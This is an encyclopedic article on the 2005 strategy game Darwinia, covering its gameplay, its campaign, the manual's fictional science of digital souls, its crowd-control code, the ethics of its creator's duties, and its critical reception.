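# Darwinia (2005): a video game about digital life and its maker

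## The game and how it is played

*Darwinia* is a single-player strategy video game that the British studio Introversion Software released for Windows on 4 March 2005. Linux and Mac versions followed later that month. It was the studio's second game, after the hacking simulation *Uplink* (2001). Chris Delay led the design, and Introversion's *Darwinia User Manual* credits him and the programmer Andrew Bainbridge as the game's creators. GameSpot's *Darwinia Review* estimates that a brisk run takes eight to ten hours.

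The player is a hacker who, while roaming the internet, stumbles on a private network containing an artificial world, also called Darwinia. Its builder, the fictional computer designer Dr Sepulveda, meant it as a virtual theme park. Its inhabitants, the Darwinians, are small green stick figures that, in the story, are sentient and evolving. A red computer virus has overrun the park, and Dr Sepulveda has no choice but to accept the intruder's help, according to the games database MobyGames. According to All The Tropes' *Darwinia*, a page on a fan-written wiki, he is by then close to wiping the whole project to stop the virus. Once he accepts, he guides the player by sending messages, setting objectives and explaining at each new site why it matters to the Darwinians' survival.

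### The look of the world

Darwinia consists mostly of small islands with jagged, fractal terrain, generated by a mathematical rule that repeats similar shapes at smaller and smaller scales. Nothing has a texture, the painted-on surface detail used in most 3D games. Gridlines run across both land and water, and GamesRadar's *Darwinia review* compared the landscape to neon graph paper. The Darwinians are completely flat figures in a three-dimensional world. When one of the larger enemies dies, it flakes apart into hundreds of thin triangles.

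This style came before the story. Delay got the original idea from the 2002 Indie Game Jam, where programmers tried to put tens of thousands of figures on screen at once. For about a year the project was a plain war game between crowds of stick men. Then the team redesigned everything around what Delay called a "retro-Tron aesthetic", after *Tron*, the 1982 film set inside a computer. Delay gave this account in *Introversion Software*, an interview for the website GameDev.net, and added that a virus made a perfect enemy for this setting because its creatures could plausibly multiply out of control. The style also suited a small team that could not afford realistic graphics.

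There are many smaller debts to the 1980s. Some loading screens imitate the ZX Spectrum, a British home computer of 1982, and Dr Sepulveda closely resembles its maker, Sir Clive Sinclair, as Wireframe's *Breaking out* points out. The aircraft that carry out airstrikes look like the aliens from *Space Invaders*. (The Darwinians' squeals come from a cat called Maddie, who has her own line in the credits.)

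Delay summarized the game as "Cannon-Fodder meets Lemmings, with a Tron theme", a description repeated in Shacknews' *Darwinia Interview*. In *Cannon Fodder*, the player leads a few tiny soldiers with the mouse. In *Lemmings*, the player gets a crowd of witless walking creatures past dangers by giving some of them special jobs. In *Darwinia*, the player has to do both at once, and most of the difficulty comes from switching between them.

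### Programs

The player does everything by running programs, which appear in the world as units. The player starts with no army and builds no base. In the original release, the player ran a program by holding down the Alt key to open a menu called the Task Manager, then drawing a shape with the mouse, such as a triangle for a Squad. Many players found the gestures hard to learn, and a patch in September 2005 let them click icons instead.

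The Task Manager can run three programs at first and, according to All The Tropes, up to five after upgrades. This limit constrains the player as money or raw materials do in other strategy games. Replacing a lost program uses no resources, so the player can be fairly careless with any single unit. According to GameWatcher's review, new Squads have to start near a building the player controls, while Engineers can also start near a Squad.

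A Squad begins as three soldiers. They fire lasers wherever the player points, with no automatic aim, and they can throw grenades. Each soldier must wait for one grenade to explode before throwing another, so a Squad of three can have only three in play at once. A grenade thrown uphill can roll back onto the Squad. Rockets and airstrikes become available later, with the same limit of one at a time per soldier.

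Lasers are enough for the commonest enemies, the Virii, which look like flat snakes made of red arrows. Other forms of the virus need different handling:

- Centipedes flee when hurt and break into smaller centipedes under fire.
- Spiders leap long distances and lay eggs. Lasers do nothing to them.
- Spore Generators hover out of reach and have to come down to lay their eggs, which is the moment to use a grenade.
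- Triffids are rooted plants that fling eggs across the map, sometimes onto a neighbouring island.
- Ants pour out of nests in large numbers and drag souls home to make more ants.

An Engineer has no weapons. Its main job is to reprogram Control Towers, which flash red while the virus holds them and yellow once the Engineer has finished. Whoever holds a tower can use the building attached to it. Two kinds of building help units travel. Radar Dishes beam them from one island to another if the player has aimed one dish at the other, and Trunk Ports link one site to the next.

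Engineers also pick up research items lying around the landscape, which supply new weapons and abilities. The player also chooses which program Dr Sepulveda should work on, and after a while he announces an improved version. The player can have him work on the Darwinians too, and their upgrades eventually include weapons.

Ordinary Darwinians take no direct orders. According to the 2006 version of Wikipedia's *Darwinia (computer game)*, this is because, in the story, Dr Sepulveda gave them free will. They wander about and run when the virus comes near. To move them, the player promotes one to Officer and gives it a destination, and any Darwinian that comes close to the Officer then heads there. A long journey takes several Officers, each sending the crowd on to the next. Research later adds a stronger order that makes nearby Darwinians follow the Officer around. Every rescue therefore involves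 herding, and the player cannot simply leave the Darwinians somewhere safe, because the mines and solar panels work only when Darwinians operate them. They start work on arrival without further orders.

### One soul, from a dead virus to a Darwinian

When a Darwinian or one of the virus's creatures dies, it leaves a soul, which in the game's fiction is a strand of its code. The player's programs don't leave souls. The soul stays near the ground for a few minutes and then floats away into the sky. An Incubator can turn it into a new Darwinian if an Engineer gets it there in time.

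At Containment, the second main site, Dr Sepulveda asks for 50 Darwinians under a tree in the middle of the map. Altered Gamer's *Darwinia Walkthrough*, a guide to the later console edition, explains how to do this. The player first beams a Squad to an island where Virii fill a valley, with an Incubator on the far side. When the Squad shoots one of the Virii, a small red soul appears where it died.

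An Engineer first reprograms the Incubator, then goes back for the soul and carries it in. The Incubator slowly turns the soul into a green Darwinian, no different from one made from a dead Darwinian's soul. It is still on the wrong island, so the player aims the local Radar Dish at a dish on the mainland and promotes another Darwinian to Officer, setting the local dish as the destination. The new Darwinian wanders into the Officer's range, walks to the dish and crosses over. A second Officer on the other side sends it on towards the tree.

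The player and the enemies draw on the same supply of souls. Spiders and Spore Generators lay eggs that hatch into Virii only when a soul fertilises them, and the Virii will use any soul they can reach. Centipedes eat souls to regrow lost segments. Souls that the player leaves on a battlefield can therefore produce the next wave of enemies.

The infection is therefore also one of the player's best sources of new Darwinians. Altered Gamer's guide describes a huge cluster of viruses at a later site as a place to "harvest" souls if the player runs short. For the same reason, a victory far from a working Incubator loses most of its value, so the guide often tells players to capture the Incubator first and keep Engineers close behind the Squad.

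### The course of the campaign

After a short introduction, the campaign opens at a site called Garden, which serves as a tutorial. The Squad has no grenades until an Engineer recovers them as research. The player clears some Virii, crosses to a second island by Radar Dish, finds the first Darwinians and retakes the tower that opens the way out.

Containment, the next location, is a hub that Dr Sepulveda has protected partly by keeping its Trunk Ports shut. Once the player arrives, Sepulveda can go on the offensive by opening them. The player finds the Officer program here and gathers the 50 Darwinians.

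The next three sites are all part of a plan to restart a weapons factory. Dr Sepulveda suggests starting with the Mine. The player clears a path to a refinery on a plateau and sends Darwinians up to run it, then does the same for the mines on the mainland while Triffids bombard the Darwinians from across the water. The site has to process twenty units of material for the factory.

The player must station Darwinians at the Generator's solar panels until output reaches 65 units. In Altered Gamer's run, the first panels produced about 31 units, and those on a second island raised the total to around 50. Two more panels, on an island without an Incubator, supplied the rest.

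The factory is the Construction Yard. Once Darwinians are working there, it produces Armour, a vehicle that carries Darwinians in bulk. Armour can also settle in place as a gun, the Battle Cannon, with Darwinians as its crew. The player needs Armour immediately, because a canyon full of ants' nests blocks the way. Altered Gamer recommends placing one cannon at the canyon's mouth, another just inside and three more in the middle. While the ants attack the guns, a Squad goes in and destroys the nests with airstrikes. From then on the player can order Armour at any site, though it always arrives at a Trunk Port.

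The campaign then moves to the Receiver, part of the machinery that returns the dead to life. Souls that nobody collects drift up to a repository at the centre of the world and come back down at the Receiver, which the Darwinians regard as sacred. The player must restart enough receiving stations, and staff them with Darwinians, to collect 50 souls a minute. The first Soul Destroyers also appear here. Until this point the player could usually revive dead Darwinians, but these fast flying creatures permanently destroy the souls they consume.

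From the Receiver, souls pass to the Pattern Buffer, which holds the basic template for a Darwinian. The player must win it back from the virus. The souls end at the Biosphere, where new Darwinians are born. There, for the first time, the player also fights Darwinians that the virus has infected and turned red. They attack in waves, and the player has to send crowds of green Darwinians through them. Infected Darwinians can also take over the player's Battle Cannons and turn them against the player.

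GameSpot's reviewer found that some objectives at these later sites took well over an hour, mostly because the maps are large and everything on them moves slowly. The player does not have to wipe out the virus to finish a site, although GameWatcher's reviewer thought this was required. Altered Gamer finished the Receiver with a large infection still in the middle of an island, and All The Tropes also reports that meeting the objectives is enough.

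The last level reveals the source of the infection.

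## Artificial life as a theme park attraction: the manual's claims and the software

Most of the invented science behind Darwinia comes from the printed manual, since the game explains little about what a soul is. Introversion's *Darwinia User Manual* combines playing instructions with mock documents from Dr Sepulveda's world. These documents, which are not entirely consistent with one another, include a magazine profile by P. Perkins, a philosopher's column and the abstract of a research paper.

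### From the Protologic 68000 to Darwinia

In the story, Sepulveda had been making Protologic computers since the early 1980s, and in 1986 he launched the Protologic 68000, which he called "the console to rule all consoles". Minor faults got worse before the launch, the press focused on them, and he sold none of his 50,000 machines. The manual reproduces a magazine advert from July 1986, two months before his company filed for bankruptcy. He then avoided the public for almost twenty years.

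Sepulveda still had warehouses full of computers, so he began linking them together, first tens, then hundreds, then thousands. Their combined power rose dramatically with each addition. He put this down to a design quirk that made neighbouring machines "resonate on a quantum level" and share data, and he named the effect Hyperprocessing. Perkins credits him with accidentally discovering quantum computing. Real computers don't behave like this, but in the story the effect explains how faulty hardware could run a whole world and, as All The Tropes points out, why that world looks like an old computer game.

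Sepulveda put his remaining money into a new firm, Darwin Research Associates, and used the linked machines to generate a fractal landscape. In Perkins's profile, Sepulveda says that life in Darwinia began by accident, as it did on Earth when lifeless chemicals reacted under the right conditions. But Perkins also writes that Sepulveda realised he could not design the inhabitants from his own knowledge and experience, so he added a system of evolution to develop their intelligence. Perhaps the accident produced the first simple creatures and evolution did the rest. By the time of the interview, Darwinia had been running for over a decade, or thousands of Darwinian generations.

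### How souls are supposed to evolve

In Perkins's account, every Darwinian receives a strand of "digital DNA", its Spirit or soul, which gives it individual characteristics. The Darwinian can also learn from its successes and failures. When it dies, its soul returns to the central store, which Sepulveda affectionately calls "Heaven". There the system sorts the souls, parses them (breaks their code into parts to read it) and imprints them on new creatures. Sepulveda describes each generation as "more intelligent and aware than the last".

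Despite the name, this is not quite Darwin's theory. Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that they pass on their traits, and that some leave more offspring because of those traits. Perkins describes the first two conditions in the profile but doesn't mention fitter Darwinians having more descendants. They probably couldn't if each soul goes into one new body.

The sorting in "Heaven" might make up for this. According to All The Tropes, the most successful souls come back mostly unchanged, while the less successful start again from a template based on the best. A good design would then spread because the store copies it, which is closer to plant breeding than to natural selection. Perkins also calls the process "spirit-enrichment". If that means a soul keeps what its last owner learned, Darwinians also inherit experience, an idea usually associated with Lamarck, the French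 naturalist who wrote half a century before Darwin.

A soul that goes into an Incubator never reaches the central store, so it is not sorted. If the manual's theory is right, a player who rescues every soul keeps the population alive but pauses its evolution.

Sepulveda's research abstract in the manual describes how the Darwinians hunted Bugs in the early years. Bugs were slow, cattle-like creatures that blundered about and sometimes broke the systems that made up the world. Sepulveda calls the hunting "emergent", meaning that nobody programmed it, and sees in it a tendency towards a self-repairing system, with the Darwinians debugging their own computer. Everyone thought the Bugs were extinct until the virus found the last of them and turned them into Spiders.

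The clearest physical changes in the manual all happen to the enemies, while the Darwinians are still flat after thousands of generations. Virii are corrupted Darwinians. An early mutation made some of them three-dimensional, which produced the Centipedes, and some of the larger Centipedes later learned to fly.

### Are the Darwinians alive?

"By any definition that I have read, the Darwinians are most definitely alive", Sepulveda tells Perkins. He believes they are as alive as any human being, and his evidence is that they are born, live, communicate, reproduce, die and learn.

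Birth, reproduction and death are relevant to whether something is alive in the biologist's sense, but "They live" only restates the conclusion. The claim that Darwinians reproduce looks the weakest, because in the life cycle Perkins describes, new Darwinians come from the central store and have no parents. The manual's philosopher, Tokugawa Iesuwa, also seems unsure how reproduction works. He asks what procedures come before and after it and whether Darwinians get married.

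Communication and learning have more to do with minds, but neither is enough for sentience, the capacity to feel or experience anything. Bacteria signal to each other with chemicals, and a spam filter learns from its mistakes. Even if Sepulveda is right about every item on his list, the Darwinians might feel nothing. The claim that they are sentient comes from the manual's overview of the game, which offers no argument for it.

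Perkins's other observations would be stronger evidence. He says that over ten years he has watched the Darwinians pass on stories and develop customs and religious beliefs, and he thinks they treat each other with more care than people do. Such behaviour would at least be hard to explain without some kind of mind.

Iesuwa relies on Descartes's "I think therefore I am". Darwinians learn, Iesuwa reasons, and learning is a mental process, so they think. Anything that thinks can make decisions, and Iesuwa concludes that Darwinians are on a level with human beings. But Descartes's argument can only assure a thinker of their own existence; it can't show whether somebody else is thinking. Iesuwa's evidence that Darwinians learn is also second-hand ("Sources assure me"), and Iesuwa leaves open whether thinking would make them alive. The manual's guide to the units is more modest about the Darwinians'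 abilities, and describes an intelligent species as something Sepulveda still dreams of evolving.

The sceptics in Perkins's profile doubt that there is any life in Darwinia. They suspect "an elaborate publicity stunt dreamt up by a struggling eccentric" who needs a boost to his ego. Their argument is about Sepulveda's credibility. He is a ruined businessman with tickets to sell, the park has not yet opened, and nearly everything Perkins reports about the Darwinians' behaviour comes from him. He has a motive to exaggerate but may still be telling the truth. An independent study of the Darwinians would settle the question, but Perkins doesn't mention one. Sepulveda hardly seems to notice his critics, including the religious and animal rights groups who object to the park itself.

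The story treats the sceptics as wrong. The player's task is to save a sentient, evolving form of life, and nothing in the playing instructions suggests that it might be a hoax.

### A park that needed guns

The manual opens with an advertisement for "the world's first virtual theme park", with tickets on sale now for "only 29.99", no currency given. This is a joke, since anyone reading the boxed manual had already bought the game. Perkins expects thousands of people at the official opening later in the year. Even Iesuwa, after a page of philosophical scruples, admits to having visited and had great fun, and recommends buying a ticket.

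Sepulveda worried that this would not be enough. He had long feared that people would overlook his work because Darwinia offered visitors no exciting action. He therefore designed a set of small video games for the park, "mostly involving guns and blowing things up", and the Squad came from these. He meant Armour for another. Only the Engineer began as a practical tool, a simple diagnostic program that helped him build the world.

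So when the virus arrives, the park's main defence is a set of leftover amusements, including the soldiers who rescue the Darwinians. Their maker created the soldiers because he thought visitors would find the Darwinians dull.

### What Introversion started with

In the fiction, the life came first and Sepulveda added the shooting. At Introversion it happened the other way round.

Delay told PC Gamer that work began in 2002. The team's first prototypes, inspired by the Indie Game Jam, were of a war game called Future War. In *Can We Have Multiplayer?*, Delay describes it as a fairly light multiplayer strategy game. Four teams, each in a primary colour, fought for control of objectives on the map. The developers planned to have the computer generate a new battlefield each time and to give each side tens of thousands of troops.

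Future War "sounded a lot of fun on paper", Delay writes, but players had too little control over such large armies. The team gradually took the multiplayer parts out. They still meant to include a multiplayer mode, but ran out of time and cut it. The finished game kept Future War's networking system, which runs underneath the single-player campaign.

The programmers had crowds of little stick men before they had any reason to call them alive. The story came only with the later *Tron* redesign, and the manual's credits thank Jonathan Bender and Jeremy Bender for additional background story. The theory of souls and evolution therefore can't have been the programmers' original plan.

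The stick men were makeshift because Introversion had no art staff. In *Ragdoll Metaphysics*, Delay described the Darwinians to Rossignol (2009) as "a classic piece of programmer art" that ended up as the lead character. Programmer art is the rough drawing a programmer makes when there is no artist.

Software generated much of Darwinia's landscape, as it does in the manual's account of Sepulveda's science, although the real process didn't need thousands of linked computers. Delay told Rossignol that the team decided roughly where they wanted mountains and let the landscape system fill in the details at random. The trees grew by a similar procedure, branching out over time.

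This saved less work than one might expect. Delay said the nine levels "took forever" to make, even before the team began testing and adjusting them. In *Good For the Soul*, The Escapist's 2006 profile of the studio, he recalled that they went without money for over a year and ran up large debts to banks and parents. He thought they would probably never have started if they had known how long and hard it would be.

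### How the game moves a crowd

The most detailed technical account is by Gary Chambers, who designed the sequel *Multiwinia* with Delay. Chambers (2009), in *Developing AI in Darwinia*, is mainly concerned with the sequel, but begins with the system that the team already had from the first game. (The manual for the 2005 game lists a Gary Chambers among the beta testers and not the programmers, so he may be describing code that others wrote.)

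The system's single controller moved Darwinians in groups. The designers placed points on each map by hand, and the software linked them based on how far apart they were and how steep the ground was between them. It made no links across mountains.

The controller gave every point a priority between 0 and 1. An unoccupied area got a fixed 0.95, so the controller would quickly send Darwinians to capture it. In most other cases, a point's priority was the average of its neighbors' priorities.

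If a point is linked to one unoccupied point with a priority of 0.95 and to two others with priorities of 0.5 and 0.35, its own priority is 0.6. Unoccupied points therefore raise the priority of the points around them, and this effect spreads across the map. The controller sends idle Darwinians to whichever neighbouring point has the highest priority, so a group two steps from the unoccupied point can move to the point at 0.6 and from there to the unoccupied one.

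On an island that the controller already held completely, large groups could collect at one point and do nothing. The team therefore added a 25% chance, each time a group moved, that the controller would ignore the priorities and pick a neighbouring point at random.

The controller chooses the neighbouring point with the highest priority 75% of the time and picks a neighbour at random the other 25%, with equal chance for each. The random pick can also select the highest-priority point, so with two neighbours the group goes there 87.5% of the time (75% plus half of 25%). With five neighbours, it goes there 80% of the time (75% plus a fifth of 25%).

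This is limited evidence about the original Darwinians. Chambers notes that enemy Darwinians, which this system steered, appear in only two or three levels late in the game. It is also unclear from the article whether the 25% rule was in the 2005 release or was added during work on the sequel.

People in artificial life don't usually work this way either. They give many simple agents a few rules each, let every agent respond to its own surroundings, and see what the group does. Chambers describes one controller that looks over the entire map and directs groups around it. That is a sensible way to run an army in a strategy game, but it means the infected Darwinians aren't deciding where to go.

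### Free will and inheritance

Much less information is available on how an individual green Darwinian works. The best source is Delay's article on multiplayer, where he explains why Darwinians made poor soldiers for the sequel. They sometimes blew themselves up with their own grenades, ran around screaming in panic, or charged in the wrong direction. He says these "deliberate flaws in their programming" made them seem more real.

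According to All The Tropes, players can see Darwinians jump in the air when excited and sometimes release kites when souls drift away uncollected. Dr Sepulveda explains the kites as a kind of funeral. Darwinians also get stuck at the water's edge and bump into buildings, which the developers presumably did not intend.

The Darwinians' free will was also a design decision. Delay writes that the team made players use Officers to "reinforce the idea" that Darwinians had wills of their own, so moving one directly would go against the story. In *Multiwinia* this proved far too slow, and he reluctantly let players command Darwinians directly. The computer's controller had never needed Officers, but Chambers's team later made it create them, mainly so that human players could see what it was doing. Free will, as Delay describes it, restricts what the player can do and doesn't explain how a Darwinian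 makes a choice.

The remaining claim is about evolution. Steam's current store page still advertises "evolving AI creatures", while GamesRadar's reviewer found that the game had nothing to do with Charles Darwin. Both can be right, since the store page describes the story and the reviewer describes what players do. Players don't breed Darwinians or select them for their traits in the campaign.

Players do that in *Creatures*, a series of games that began in the 1990s. *Loading World* (Mackie, 2009), a doctoral thesis on games of this kind, describes how the games' animals, the Norns, mate, lay eggs and pass on a digital genetic code. Players bred them for particular traits and worked together to decipher the code before the developers released it. Some left the game running at high speed to get through many generations quickly. Its programmer, Steve Grand, made a claim as bold as Sepulveda's,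 that *Creatures* was probably the closest thing to a new form of life on Earth in four billion years. Mackie declines to say whether Norns are alive, but they certainly inherit traits.

The theory in *Darwinia*'s manual requires a soul to carry something of its old owner into the next Darwinian. Neither Delay nor Chambers mentions any such thing in the software, but neither set out to explain what a soul contains, so their silence doesn't prove that it is missing. Whether a Darwinian in the running game inherits any trait is undocumented, though the source code ought to show it. *Darwinia and Multiwinia source code released* (LewieP, 2010), a July 2010 post on the Penny Arcade forums, announced that Introversion was selling the complete source code of both games for £30.

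## What Dr Sepulveda owes the Darwinians: the evidence of the story

If the Darwinians are alive, as Dr Sepulveda insists, he is selling tickets to stare at living creatures. In Introversion Software's manual, his critics object to this before the park has opened. Perkins reports harsh criticism from religious groups and "faint mumblings" from animal rights activists. They fear that the Darwinians' "god" is exploiting them in a "virtual zoo", where no real-world law protects them.

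The religious objection can have little to do with the Darwinians' welfare. One of the mock articles on the game's official website is a sermon by a preacher called Jeremiah Rove. According to the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, Rove calls Sepulveda a blasphemer for creating life from nothing, which Rove believes only God can do, and urges his congregation to form a mob and go after Sepulveda and his work. If the mob wrecked the computers, it would kill every Darwinian. On Rove's view, Sepulveda committed the offence by creating the first Darwinian, and treating the creatures well would not reduce it.

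The zoo objection is about the Darwinians themselves, and it needs much less proof, since an animal can suffer in a cage without being able to reason about it. The comparison is imperfect because nobody captured the Darwinians, and Darwinia is the only place they can live. Sepulveda could still turn the visitors away, but the legal worry would remain, as he owns the machines and could presumably delete everyone on them without breaking any law.

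### Iesuwa's argument

Tokugawa Iesuwa wrote his column for the fictional *Weekly Philosopher*. He wonders whether Darwinians have legal rights, whether they could become citizens or claim welfare, and whether they are technically employed. (The last question is a fair one, since the campaign depends on Darwinians working unpaid in mines and at solar panels.) His main argument has four steps:

1. Darwinians learn, so they think.
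2. Anything that thinks can make decisions, so Darwinians rank with human beings.
3. According to Kant, nobody may exploit a rational being.
4. Actively intervening in the Darwinians' affairs is therefore wrong, and equivalent to "pre-emptive war".

Even if Darwinians think, step 2 is a big jump. A chess program decides between moves, and few people would rank it with a human being. Kant himself thought people have a special dignity because they can set their own goals and act on moral principles, which takes more than making decisions. Iesuwa could have pointed to the Darwinians' customs and care for one another, which Perkins describes a few pages earlier, but he doesn't. He could also have argued that anything able to suffer deserves some consideration. That would support the animal rights activists, though it wouldn't by itself make a Darwinian the equal of a human.

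Step 4 has a separate problem. Kant's rule forbids treating people merely as tools for one's own purposes, and intervening to rescue somebody doesn't do that. Kant also thought we have a duty to help others. The mention of pre-emptive war is odd too, because the Darwinians threaten nobody. It is probably a dig at the invasion of Iraq, which began two years before the game came out.

Iesuwa then admits that he has already been inside. He explains that a virus has got in and "now we must assist the Darwinians", which would be a decent excuse for entering. But he recommends the trip to his readers because he enjoyed it.

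Anyone reading the manual is about to do the same. The player has paid to be entertained by a rescue, and without the disaster there would be very little game. Enjoying the rescue doesn't make it wrong, since firefighters may enjoy their work. But what is fun for the player can differ from what is good for the Darwinians. In a user review on GameSpot, one player asks what value we place in "these tiny lives" and what responsibility we have for digital creatures we create. The same player found collecting souls a menial chore that slowed the game down, and gave up at the end of the second level without enough Darwinians to finish it.

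### The face in the sky

The last level is set at a temple that the Darwinians built to Sepulveda. *Darwinia and Simulation* (Packard, 2019), by a computing lecturer who has finished the game many times, gives the fullest account of what happened there.

While working on Darwinia, Sepulveda accidentally sent his webcam video to the system that draws its sky. The Darwinians saw his face in the sky and took him for God. They made statues of him and started building the temple, eager to hear from him. According to TV Tropes, he regrets the accident.

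The Darwinians then redirected one of Darwinia's portals, hoping to speak to him, and it gave them access to his computer. They searched his files for messages and found blueprints of Darwinia, from which they learned that they were living in a simulation. The idea had never occurred to them, Packard writes, and they didn't know how to handle it.

The Darwinians also found Sepulveda's e-mail program and began downloading his mail, believing it came from God. Three of the e-mails were spam heavily infected with a virus. The environment that let the Darwinians evolve also let the virus corrupt them into new forms, until the virus had almost wiped them out. The player finishes the campaign by destroying the infected e-mails, which appear in the landscape as cubes.

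Packard concludes that the Darwinians are inadvertently responsible for their own near-destruction, and compares them to Adam and Eve, who brought death on the human race. This is a little hard on the Darwinians. In Genesis, God tells Adam which tree to leave alone. The Darwinians had no such warning that we know of, and they could hardly have known what spam was. The disaster wouldn't have happened without them, but the same is true of Sepulveda, whose face encouraged the worship and whose computer held the mail. It is also true of whoever wrote the virus. (TV Tropes thinks the game heavily implies that it is Revelation, a virus from *Uplink*.)

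Whether Sepulveda is at fault depends on what he could have foreseen. He didn't plan the webcam accident, and nobody would have predicted that his creatures would mistake spam for scripture. But by the time Perkins interviewed him he had been watching the Darwinians for ten years. He knew that they had religious beliefs, and he was proud that each generation was cleverer than the last. He also knew that their world could break, because the Bugs used to damage its systems just by blundering into them. He didn't need to predict the exact disaster to keep a population like that away from the computer where he read his mail. This looks like negligence, although of a very ordinary kind, since plenty of people have let a virus in through their e-mail.​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​

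He has a duty to repair the damage even if he is blameless, because he best understands how Darwinia works and the Darwinians can't call anyone else. If TV Tropes is right that he was seriously considering wiping the project, he came close to failing in that duty. Wiping Darwinia would have stopped the virus by killing everyone it threatened. That might have been a mercy if they had no hope of rescue, but many of the infected still had souls that an Incubator could turn back into Darwinians.

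### Deaths that may not be final

Packard writes that before the virus came, Darwinians could not truly die, because each soul went back to the central store and returned in a new body. The Soul Destroyers ended this cycle, and according to TV Tropes their victims leave ghosts behind in the world. Sepulveda had believed that souls could not be destroyed, and after thousands of generations he may have had good reason to. But once the Soul Destroyers appear, towards the end of the game, he and the player know that any Darwinian they send into the open could be lost for good.

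The Soul Destroyers are descended from Virii, which Altered Gamer's *Darwinia Game Guide* calls the corrupted souls of Darwinians. The player, who is trying to save the Darwinians, therefore spends much of the campaign shooting at what the virus has turned some of them into.

The player shoots one of the Virii, and an Engineer takes its soul to an Incubator. If a Darwinian simply is its soul, this is closer to medicine than to killing, because the victim gets its old life back. If the soul is only a set of instructions, the player has killed one creature and built another from its code.

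The English philosopher John Locke held that being the same person over time depends on consciousness, including memory of what one did before. The manual gives each soul individual characteristics and the ability to learn, but it is vague about memories. A Darwinian that came back with the same temperament and no memories would be rather like a dead person's identical twin, and its return wouldn't make the earlier death harmless.

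The less successful Darwinians seem to be even worse off. If TV Tropes is right that their souls start again from a template, very little of the original creature can survive, and Packard's claim that nobody in Darwinia could really die was too optimistic even before the virus arrived.

The Darwinians' behaviour doesn't settle the matter. They scream and run from danger, but their kite funerals suggest that they expect a soul to go somewhere. People who believe in an afterlife hold funerals too. Even a perfect rebirth would not take away the fear they feel before dying, and the survivors might never meet the reborn Darwinian.

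TV Tropes suggests a way to deal with a Darwinian that keeps banging its head against a building. The player promotes it to Officer, terminates it like any other program and has an Engineer collect the soul, hoping it will be less stupid in its next life. There is nothing wrong with this if rebirth makes death harmless, but Sepulveda could hardly approve while maintaining that Darwinians are as alive as any human being.

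### Making the Darwinians fight

The Squad does most of the fighting for most of the campaign. It suits the job because its soldiers are programs without souls, and the player can replace them freely. At the Biosphere, however, the player cannot win without trusting the Darwinians to fight for themselves, as the games blog Electron Dance points out.

TV Tropes' *YMMV / Darwinia*, a page of players' opinions, lists the Biosphere as the game's best level. The player commands an army of Darwinians that takes the facility from infected Darwinians, one Incubator at a time. Nearly all the enemies are Darwinians too, so the fight is more even, which the page lists as part of the appeal. Within the story, it is bad to arrange an even fight for creatures one is trying to protect. TV Tropes' main page on the game lists the same battle under "Cannon Fodder".

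Sepulveda has a defence. Without the Biosphere no new Darwinians can be born in the usual way, and most people accept that a population facing extinction may take up arms. The manual also describes his dream as a species "capable of sustaining themselves in a digital world", and Darwinians who could not hold their own birthplace would be far from that.

But the Darwinians don't choose to fight, even though they supposedly have free will. The player chooses where the Officers send them, and Sepulveda develops the weapons when the player asks for them, without either of them consulting the Darwinians. The case for arming the Darwinians is strong, but it would be stronger if they could refuse.

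### The distant father

Perkins writes that Sepulveda sees himself as a "benevolent but distant father-figure" to the Darwinians. In Electron Dance's reading, the whole story is about failed parenting and children who have to grow up quickly because of it. The Darwinians were merely curious about their maker when they broke into his e-mail. By the final scenes they are battle-shocked, and have to come to terms with what they have done and what they now know about a larger, more dangerous world.

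This reading fits the cause of the disaster well. The Darwinians went through Sepulveda's mail because they wanted to hear from him. A less distant father might have told them who he was, or at least explained the face, and they would have had less reason to search his mail.

Some makers in fiction have treated their creations worse than Sepulveda does. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction compares *Darwinia* to Theodore Sturgeon's 1941 short story "Microcosmic God", in which a scientist breeds a race of tiny, fast-living creatures and puts them in danger so that they will invent things for him. Sepulveda became a god by mistake and seems to want the Darwinians to do well for their own sake, although he also wants paying visitors.

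The plot also supports a kinder view of him. He stays with the Darwinians when he could leave, and he accepts help from a hacker who has just broken into his network. He works on better programs throughout the campaign and guides the player through restoring the cycle of rebirth. His motives may be mixed, since the official description on MobyGames mentions billions of dollars of research alongside the Darwinians' simulated lives. A parent can fail badly and still do a great deal to put things right, so this view is compatible with Electron Dance's.

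Philosophers have also compared the makers of artificial beings to parents. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that if people created artificial beings with minds like ours, they would probably owe those beings more than they owe human strangers, because they would be responsible for the beings' existence and, to a large extent, for whether their lives went well. Joanna Bryson, by contrast, argues in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018) that societies can choose whether to build machines that have a moral claim on them, and that they shouldn't. Sepulveda's first creatures appeared by accident. Bryson's argument might give him a reason not to start a second Darwinia, but it doesn't cover how he should treat the Darwinians he already has.

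On Schwitzgebel and Garza's view, Dr Sepulveda would owe the Darwinians more than removing the virus. They have found out that their world is a simulation and that their God is a man with a webcam, and he is the obvious person to explain both. Neither Packard nor Electron Dance describes him doing so, and during the campaign his messages go to the player.

### After the rescue

*Multiwinia* takes place after the virus has gone. Sepulveda has declared Darwinia safe, though he is worried that the Darwinians had to fight their infected kin. Over time the Darwinians become more aggressive, split into tribes and go to war with one another.

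TV Tropes describes four tribes that are constantly at war, though none of them really knows why it started, and that attack each other with meteor showers and nuclear strikes. The system that Sepulveda and the player worked to repair now supplies the war with soldiers, because the souls of the dead return to it, except for those caught by the dark forests, which haunt the old battlefields forever.

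This makes the Biosphere look worse in hindsight. The sequel's story links the fighting there to the later wars, at least in Sepulveda's own mind, and if he is right to worry, his duty didn't end when the last infected e-mail was gone. He had armed a frightened population and owed them some help with the consequences. But he isn't to blame for everything that followed. If the Darwinians have free will, at some point their wars become their own responsibility, just as parents stop being responsible for what their grown children do.

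The story may be a poor guide to when that point comes, because Introversion needed the Darwinians to fight no matter what Sepulveda did. A multiplayer game needs sides, and the studio had planned a war between four coloured teams in Future War before it thought of Sepulveda or his park.

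## Reviews, awards, sales and later life

Most critics liked *Darwinia*. Metacritic, a website that averages review scores, gives the PC version 84 out of 100 and the 2010 Xbox 360 edition 80. Eurogamer gave the PC game 9 out of 10, the magazine Edge gave it 7, and GameRevolution gave it a C+.

### What the critics argued about

Nearly every reviewer praised the game's look. Even GameRevolution's *Darwinia Review*, which gave the game a C+, ranked its atmosphere with that of big-budget games. VideoGamer's *Darwinia Review*, which gave it 8 out of 10, recalled finishing the Generator, when music started and blue pulses ran along the power lines. Keiser (2006), in Worthplaying's *PC Review*, admired how the story justifies the dated graphics.

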